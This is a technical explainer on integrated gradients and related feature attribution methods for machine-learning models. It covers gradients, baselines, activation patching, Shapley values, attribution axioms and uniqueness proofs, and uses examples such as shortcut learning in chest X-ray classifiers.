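# Integrated Gradients and Other Feature Attribution Methods as Tests of What Affects a Model's Prediction

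## What it means for a part of the input to affect a prediction

Feature attribution methods are used to explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input (a pixel of an image, a word of a text, a column of a table) a number that is supposed to measure how much that part contributed to the prediction. Integrated gradients, which three researchers at Google published in 2017, is one of the best known. Researchers now also use these methods to score parts inside a model, such as single neurons, and often pair the scores with experiments in which they remove or replace a part and measure how the output changes. Whether the scores should agree with the experiments depends on what "contributed" means, and people use the word in several senses.

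### Output scores, baselines and interventions

A trained model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by a fixed calculation. An image classifier takes pixel intensities and returns one score per label. A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To explain a prediction, we have to choose one number to explain, the output score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit of the class in question. Work on language models often uses the logit of the correct answer minus that of a competing one, as in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026). The choice matters because a part of the input that raises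 the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount affects both logits but not their difference.

A feature is one part of the input that can receive a score. A component is a part inside the model, such as a neuron or an attention head (which moves information between token positions). Much of the same mathematics applies to both, because the values inside one layer are the input to the rest of the network.

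The gradient of the output score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes very slightly. In a linear model, this gradient is the feature's coefficient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, treats the gradient as the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a deep network. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradients for all features, which is much of their appeal.

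Assigning credit for a prediction to part of the input requires a point of comparison, although computing a gradient does not. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare it with a case where the cause was absent. They represent this absence with a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image or, for text, zeros in place of each word's numerical encoding. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Most attribution methods divide up f(x) − f(x′), the output score at the actual input x minus the output score at the baseline x′.

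Ablation removes a feature or component by overwriting its value, for example with zero or with its average over a dataset, and running the model again. Activation patching is a more selective way to intervene on components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component overwritten by its saved value, and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment picks out components that deal with the landmark. Ablating a component would also disturb whatever it does for English grammar or for recognising a statement of fact. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead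 test for components that deal with the prompt's language.

### Why anyone asks which parts matter

People often use attribution methods because they suspect that a model does well on test data for reasons that have nothing to do with its task. The horse Clever Hans, for example, seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) collect attributions over whole datasets to find such "Clever Hans" behaviour, since checking heatmaps one by one takes too long.

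DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way earlier publications had, with COVID-19-positive chest X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore lined up perfectly with the diagnosis. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that show which side of the patient is which. To test whether these markers affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, a roughly millionfold increase in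 the odds. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by the reported p-values, no random patch lowered the positive image's score as far, and four raised the negative image's score further. The test used a single pair of images, but the control makes it hard to attribute the shifts to the pasting itself.

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) reports a removal experiment on a larger collection of chest X-rays. Models trained on full images detected all five conditions better with the lungs masked out than with only the lungs visible. Some of this is to be expected, because an enlarged heart, one of the five, lies mostly outside the lung outline, and fluid around the lungs may do so too. The result is harder to explain for pneumonia, which occurs in the lungs, yet the models' score for it stayed above chance until the mask covered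 the entire image.

Attributions also help with debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by answer type, and found that the word "charles" triggered the yes/no label. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led them to find a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

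With language models, researchers usually want to find where in the network a behaviour arises. They have used activation patching to locate factual associations, study bias and trace circuits, which are subsets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Kadu and colleagues call activation patching a central experimental tool of the field.

### Four questions in one

"Does this part matter?" can mean any of the following, for a part i, an input x and a baseline x′.

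- Does a tiny change in the part alter the output? This is local sensitivity, and the gradient at x measures it.
- Does removing the part alone alter the output? This is necessity given the rest: f(x) minus the output score when part i takes its baseline value and everything else stays put.
- Does adding the part alone to the baseline produce the output? This is sufficiency: the output score when part i takes its actual value and everything else stays at baseline, minus f(x′).
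- What share of the total change does the part receive? This is contribution, and the usual requirement on it is completeness: the shares of all parts must add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Even in a linear model, the input that the prediction is most sensitive to may not be the one that contributes most to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would account for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Both rankings of the investments are right.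 Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product of gradient and amount a global one, since only the product depends on a comparison with a baseline (here, investing nothing).

The right question depends on the user. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would lower the predicted risk of default. An auditor may want to know whether the output responds to a watermark on an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat both as questions about how the model behaves near the given input. "Near" can cover a sizeable range, but a gradient describes only how the model responds to infinitesimal changes.

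The words "necessity" and "sufficiency" also have more than one meaning. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces logical, probabilistic and causal versions of them through the philosophical literature. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests sufficiency by holding one feature fixed, letting all the others vary, and checking how often the model's decision stays the same. This test covers many settings of the other features, whereas the test above, which adds the feature to a baseline, covers only one.

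### Two small functions

Two functions of two features show how much the answers can differ. Take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Both min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁ × x₂ go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Either feature alone is enough to raise the first function to its maximum of 1, but the second equals 1 only if both features are present.

| At input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
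| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient for each feature | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output when one feature goes to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output when both go to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when one feature alone joins the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Equal shares of the total change | ½ each | ½ each |

For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, both gradients are 0 because a tiny change to either feature leaves the output at 1. This is called saturation, where the gradient vanishes in a flat region although a large change would alter the output. Setting one feature to 0 also leaves the output at 1, because the sum is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, and restoring either one brings it back to 1. Looking only at gradients and the removal of single features would therefore wrongly suggest that neither feature matters.

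The product behaves in the opposite way. The gradient for each feature equals the value of the other feature, which is 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, and adding either one alone to the baseline does not change the output.

The last row follows from completeness and the requirement that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, so it gives each feature ½ in both functions. These scores are valid shares of the total, but you can't tell from them whether either feature is enough on its own or both are needed. The removal effects don't add up to the total change, which is 1 for both functions. They sum to 0 for min(1, x₁ + x₂) and to 2 for the product.

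With plain addition, x₁ + x₂, the gradient, the effect of removal, the effect of addition and the share no longer disagree. All four are 1 for each feature. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. The five gradient-based and removal-based methods they compare predict the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case all five give the same result.

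Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two patterns inside language models, as OR gates and AND gates. In their terms, noising patches values from a corrupted run into a clean one to test which components are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run to test which components are sufficient to restore it. Noising only one input of an OR gate has no effect, and neither does denoising only one input of an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, which represents plain addition. It also points out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so cannot fully recover OR gates.

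Their made-up example of an AND gate is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the two words' encodings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects everything before it. So a component can be sufficient in this sense even when the behaviour also depends on components upstream.

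This makes it easy to read too much into a null result. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, copies a value from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". It concludes that if the output does not move towards "Paris", the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". The product function is a counterexample, because adding x₁ alone changes nothing even though x₁ is one of the two inputs the output needs.

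### Calculating a score and running an experiment

A gradient is computed from the intact model at the actual input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along an assumed path, the straight line from baseline to input, on which all the features change together. For the two functions above, that line runs along the diagonal and never passes through (1, 0) or (0, 1), where only one feature is present and one function gives 1 while the other gives 0. An intervention tests the model at those points by changing one feature and rerunning the model.

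*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) checked common explanation methods against formal definitions of sufficiency and necessity and found that many don't reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

Some attribution methods already intervene on the input. Anders and colleagues sort the field into four families: methods that perturb the input and observe the output, methods that use gradients, methods that pass the output score backwards through the layers and divide it along the way, and methods that fit a simpler model to the behaviour around one input. Perturbation directly measures how changing the input affects the output, but it is slow, and Ancona and colleagues mention that it can take hours for a single image. They also show that covering parts of an image with grey patches produces different attribution maps depending on the patch size,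 and that the main subject stands out only when the patches are large.

Rerunning the model on an edited input also doesn't guarantee that only the intended part has changed. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease finding at a time to chest X-rays that had none, and the predictions of existing diagnostic models rose for other findings too. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models likely use one disease as a shortcut for another. That may well be true, but for most of the added findings, radiologists also saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35 to 50 percent of the edited images. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images may have been correct.

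### The model and the world

All four questions concern the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the inputs as causes of the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations among the real things that the inputs describe. They consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data where the two features always match and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output does not depend on x₂. Suppose a method scores x₂ by how much learning its value changes the expected output. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1, which raises the expected output from ½ to 1. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known, then gives x₂ a score of ¼. If the method instead sets x₂ to 1 and leaves x₁ to vary as before, x₂ gets a score of 0.

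Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They are right about changes in the world, where a person whose income rises may also move house or borrow more. But anyone with access to the model can test a change in its input without such assumptions, by making the change and running the model.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this difference on real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. A score that intervenes on the inputs must give body mass index zero, because the model does not use it. A score that follows the correlations in the data gives it some credit, because body mass index varies with features the model does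 use. Chen and colleagues consider both scores legitimate for different purposes. A bank's customer needs the first, which is true to the model. In the paper's test on loan data, resetting the features that this score ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those the second score ranked highest.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to know what affects the response itself, not just a model's prediction of it. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000 and fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one or a few from each correlated group. A lasso can give a gene that drives the response a coefficient of zero because it uses a correlated gene instead. Removing the first gene from the input would then leave the prediction unchanged, even though that gene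 is a cause of the response. The laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays are the opposite case, since they have a large influence on the prediction but none on the disease.

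## How integrated gradients extends the plain gradient

The simplest attribution score is the gradient itself. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for image classifiers that gives each pixel the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values. Because it uses absolute values, this version does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output score.

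Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, giving xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For the two investments in the previous section, this product was the amount each added to the final capital. In a deep network, it is a less accurate measure of a feature's contribution because it uses the slope at x as if it were constant between zero and x.

### A flat region

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show how the plain gradient can fail. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x.

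With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output differs by 1, and only x can account for the difference. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1.

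Real classifiers have such flat regions too. A predicted probability flattens out as it approaches 1, so the gradient can be smallest where the model is most confident.

### Other ways to repair the gradient

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, as long as the gradients keep their signs, which they don't in versions that average absolute values. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes about 16 percent of the copies below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it gives 0.02. The score is no longer zero, but its size depends on the noise and has no fixed relation to the rise of 1 in the output.

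Other methods change backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by sending a signal from the output back through the layers. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal, so it cannot show negative influence, as Wang and colleagues point out. This happens in a network I will call network A, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). Raising a positive x₂ lowers the output whenever the output is positive. Any signal sent back toward x₂ is negative, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives x₂ a score of zero at every input.

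DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) deal with saturation by taking large steps instead of infinitesimal ones. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input, then replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the one-feature example, this ratio is ½, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the correct total of 1. LRP divides the output score among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

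DeepLIFT and LRP can give the same features different scores in two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare network A, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with network B, which computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Their outputs are identical for every input, because both are 0 when x₁ is below 1, and otherwise the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The basic rules of DeepLIFT and LRP give x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B.

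In both networks, x₁ has no effect until it passes 1, so only the last 2 of its rise from 0 to 3 can affect the output. In network B, an inner ReLU that takes only x₁ as input removes the first 1, and DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 2. In network A, the outer ReLU removes it. That ReLU's input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT multiplies both features' scores by ½. Gradients don't depend on how a network breaks the function into steps, because by the chain rule, multiplying and adding the derivatives of the steps always gives the derivative of the whole function. Ratios of finite changes aren't guaranteed to combine this way once a unit has several inputs. IG uses only gradients, and it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

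Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, find the same fault in Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values layer by layer. For the function x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives the features scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. Shapley values for the function as a whole are ⅓ each.

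Most of these differences vanish in networks where every nonlinear step is a ReLU and no layer adds a constant (a bias, like the −1 in network A). Halving the input to such a network halves every value in it, and no ReLU switches on or off between zero and x. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, so IG with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as equivalent to gradient times input in these networks too. The products also add up to the output score, although Sarpong and Commey say this happens only in linear models.

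### The formula and its total

For feature i, input x and baseline x′, the definition is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line.

Completeness follows in three steps. Write g(α) for the output score at the point α of the way along, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

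g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG scores, so Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues state this result for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions are not enough. Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its average gradient is zero. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, including common networks, as long as the gradient exists at almost every point of the line.

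The gradient may not exist anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on this line, so the gradient does not exist at any of them. Software still returns scores, but they can depend on how the maximum is coded. If the network computes it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software uses the common convention that ReLU has gradient 0 at 0, then x₂ gets the entire score. Swapping the features in the code gives the entire score to x₁.

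Near such a tie, the scores can jump. IG assigns the entire attribution to x₁ at (1, 0.99) and to x₂ at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that for networks with ReLU or max there may be no limit on how fast IG scores change with the input. There is a limit if the model's gradient changes gradually.

### Computing it

In practice a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

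IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

The procedure is short.

1. Construct m inputs at equal intervals along the line from the baseline to x.
2. Compute the gradient of the output score at each of them. This takes one forward and one backward pass per input, and they can run as a batch.
3. Average the gradients for each feature and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Add up all the scores and compare the sum with f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m.

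Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. In the one-feature example, one step gives a score of 0 because the only gradient comes from the input itself. With a zero baseline, one-step IG is the same as gradient times input. Twenty steps give 0.90 and 300 steps give 0.993. Most of this error comes from evaluating the gradient at the end of each interval, and using the midpoints instead gives exactly 1 with 20 steps.

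The gap is a useful check because computing it requires only two extra numbers, the output scores at the input and at the baseline. But it checks only the total, so it doesn't detect errors that cancel, as when the approximation overstates one feature's score and understates another's by the same amount.

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and IG gives each number a score. We then add the scores within a token to get the token's score. By completeness, the token scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′), which would not be true if we added absolute values instead. The token's score also stays the same if we rotate the axes of the embedding space and adjust the model to match, even though the scores of the individual dimensions change.

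The same reasoning works for any group of features. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the scores of a pixel's colour channels. They also study a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, they report that bonded pairs of atoms together contribute 46 percent of the output score, and unbonded pairs −3 percent.

### Six requirements

Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attribution methods by experiment and decided against it. With every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from unnatural inputs created by the test, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method. So they wrote down properties a good method should have, which they call axioms. In the table, Aᵢ(f) is the score a method gives feature i when it explains f at input x with baseline x′.

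| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output differs, that feature gets a score other than zero | If xⱼ = x′ⱼ for all j ≠ i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | If f(z) = g(z) for all z, then A(f) = A(g) |
| Dummy | A feature that the function never depends on gets zero | If ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0 everywhere, then Aᵢ(f) = 0 |
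| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the scores | A(af + bg) = aA(f) + bA(g) |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in the output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping features i and j never changes f, xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f) |

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity, while DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. IG satisfies all six axioms wherever its integral exists. It is implementation invariant because it uses only gradients, which depend only on the function, and it is linear because gradients and integrals are both linear. A dummy feature gets zero attribution because its gradient is zero everywhere along the path. Two interchangeable features that start and end at equal values stay equal along the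 straight line, so their gradients match at every point and they get equal attributions.

Lundstrom and colleagues explain that sensitivity follows from completeness for IG because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every unchanged feature a score of zero. If only one feature has changed, it must therefore receive the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues also derive sensitivity from completeness, and Sarpong and Commey repeat the derivation as a general rule, but it doesn't hold for every complete method. For example, a method that always assigns the whole change to x₁ is complete, but it violates sensitivity whenever only x₂ has changed.

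### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

Economists had already studied how to divide a total cost among the participants in a shared project. Let xᵢ be participant i's demand and f(x) the cost of meeting everyone's demands. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule that is the same as IG with a zero baseline. The rule considers what one more unit for participant i would cost at each point as all demands grow from zero to x in the same proportion. It charges participant i the average of these marginal costs for each unit demanded.

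Integrated gradients (IG) is also a limit of Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over all orders of switching the features one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's change into m equal pieces and treat each piece as a separate feature. If m is large, a random order of all the pieces moves the original features at nearly the same relative pace, so the path from baseline to input stays close to a straight line. For a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's pieces therefore approaches that feature's IG score as m grows.

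A path method generalises IG by replacing the straight line from baseline to input with another route. Each feature's score is the change in output due to that feature's movement along the route. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁ × x₂, drawing the route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside the unit square. The area under the route is the score of x₁, and the area above it is the score of x₂. IG's diagonal route gives each feature ½, while raising x₁ to 1 before changing x₂ gives everything to x₂. Every route satisfies completeness because the two areas always add up to 1, the total change in output.

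Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that do not hold as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They allowed an exception for averages over several paths, such as Shapley values.

The claim about path methods relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. The theorem covers routes on which no feature reverses direction, and it assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no one pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so attribution has to allow negative scores. Lundstrom and colleagues show that allowing them admits methods that the theorem excludes. For example, a route for x₁ × x₂ could make a full circuit of the unit square, anticlockwise from (0, 0), and then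 go along the bottom and up the right side to (1, 1). This route gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. It meets the four requirements, yet x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Routes that reverse direction also occur in practice. When the input moves along a straight line, the value of a neuron inside the network can rise and then fall, and an extension of IG that scores neurons follows those changes.

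Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding a requirement called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this requirement along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over one or more paths on which no feature reverses direction. IG and Shapley values are both among them.

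The claim about symmetry fails because symmetry only constrains features that share both their baseline value and their input value. Lerma and Lucas construct a curved route that satisfies symmetry. A simpler route moves every feature towards its input value at the same speed and stops each one when it arrives. Features that share both values move together, so this route satisfies symmetry too. But for x₁ × x₂ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, it gives ½ to x₁ and 2½ to x₂, while IG gives 1½ to each. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) has an example from actual use, a route that adapts to the model's gradients. Its appendix proves that symmetry still holds, contrary to what Sarpong and Commey write.

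Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair this claim by adding affine scale invariance, the requirement that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. The equal-speed route fails this requirement. If we measure x₂ in units three times as large, the input becomes (1, 1), both features reach their final values at the same time, and each feature's score becomes 1½. They prove that IG is the only method based on a single route along which no feature reverses direction that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. They also prove that each of the following sets of requirements singles out IG among attribution methods in general.

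- Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality applies when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, and it requires scores in proportion to the features' values. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), IG divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Shapley values are 170 and 46.
- Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. If a feature's gradient in one model is never larger than some feature's gradient in another model, its score per unit of change must not be larger either. (For networks with ReLUs, the proof also needs non-decreasing positivity or a slightly stronger version of this condition.)
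- For smooth functions only, a rule for products of powers, plus a continuity condition that extends the rule to other functions. In x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, the rule gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, because x₁ supplies 100 of the 101 factors. Shapley values split it in half.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post about scoring the parts of a hidden layer, gives another argument for the straight line. We can describe a layer's values with any set of axes. If we rotate the axes until all the activity lies along one of them, that axis should get the whole score and the others zero. With a zero baseline, only the straight line guarantees this. The post builds on Friedman's theorem, so its argument also has to assume non-decreasing positivity.

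Given uniqueness results like these, choosing a method amounts to choosing which requirements it must meet. Insensitivity to units is hard to object to. Proportionality makes sense for investors who pool identical dollars, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for the inputs of a model. They doubt that any single method is best for every purpose.

### IG and Shapley values on a minimum

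Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller of the two. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ throughout, and IG gives the entire change of 1 to x₁. For the Shapley values there are two orders to consider. Whichever feature comes first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and the one that comes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. (For the same function at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition again gives ½ each.)

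Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". IG credits only x₁, the bottleneck, because at every point along the line a small increase in x₁ would have raised the output and a small increase in x₂ would not. Shapley values reflect that the output needs both features. IG's answer is misleading here for anyone who wants to predict the effect of removing a feature, because it gives x₂ a score of 0 even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This score doesn't violate sensitivity, which applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline.

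IG takes much less compute than exact Shapley values, though. Exact Shapley values require averaging over all possible orders of switching on the features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order takes 10,000 runs of the model.

### The same score for opposite functions

For the two toy functions in the previous section, the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α).

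Along this line, min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 2α until α reaches ½ and stays at 1 after that. The gradient for each feature is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages ½. For x₁ × x₂, the gradient for each feature is the value of the other feature, α, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages ½. Since each feature changes by 1, IG gives ½ to each feature in both functions, even though removing one feature leaves the first function at 1 and reduces the second to 0.

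As the previous section noted, completeness and symmetry alone fix how the total is divided here, so the straight-line path is not the reason for the division, and Shapley values are the same. To see what the division leaves out, we can split the total into the effect of adding x₁ alone to the baseline, the effect of adding x₂ alone, and a joint term for the remainder. The table includes the plain average of the two features for comparison.

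| Baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of adding one feature alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Joint term | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when one feature goes to 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| IG score of each feature | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In min(1, x₁ + x₂), the joint term of −1 corrects for counting the same output twice. In x₁ × x₂, the joint term is the entire output. A method that divides the total into one score per feature has to include the joint term in those scores. Here each feature gets half of it, so each score is 1 − ½ in the first function and 0 + ½ in the second. The score equals the effect of removing the feature only for the average, which has no joint term.

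A commenter on Apollo Research's post was willing to give up completeness for this kind of reason, saying that no sensible method can satisfy it. The reply was that scores without a fixed total hardly count as attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues list interactions between features as one of the questions their method leaves open.

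## The choice of baseline and path

IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they explain why the model produced this output rather than its output at the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the comparison, and therefore what the scores explain.

Suppose a linear model prices flats at $3,000 per square metre plus $40,000 per bathroom. A flat of 80 square metres with three bathrooms comes to $360,000. The average flat in the city has 60 square metres and two bathrooms, while the average flat in the same building has 75 square metres and one bathroom.

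| Baseline | Price at the baseline | Score of floor area | Score of bathrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City average | $260,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Building average | $265,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |

Floor area ranks first with one baseline and bathrooms rank first with the other. The model is linear, so its gradients are the same everywhere, and neither the path nor numerical error contributes to the reversal. The flat costs more than the city average mainly because of its size, and more than its neighbours mainly because of its bathrooms.

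### Features that match the baseline

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however much the model depends on it. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG highlights bright pixels in the background and leaves the centre of the beetle blank.

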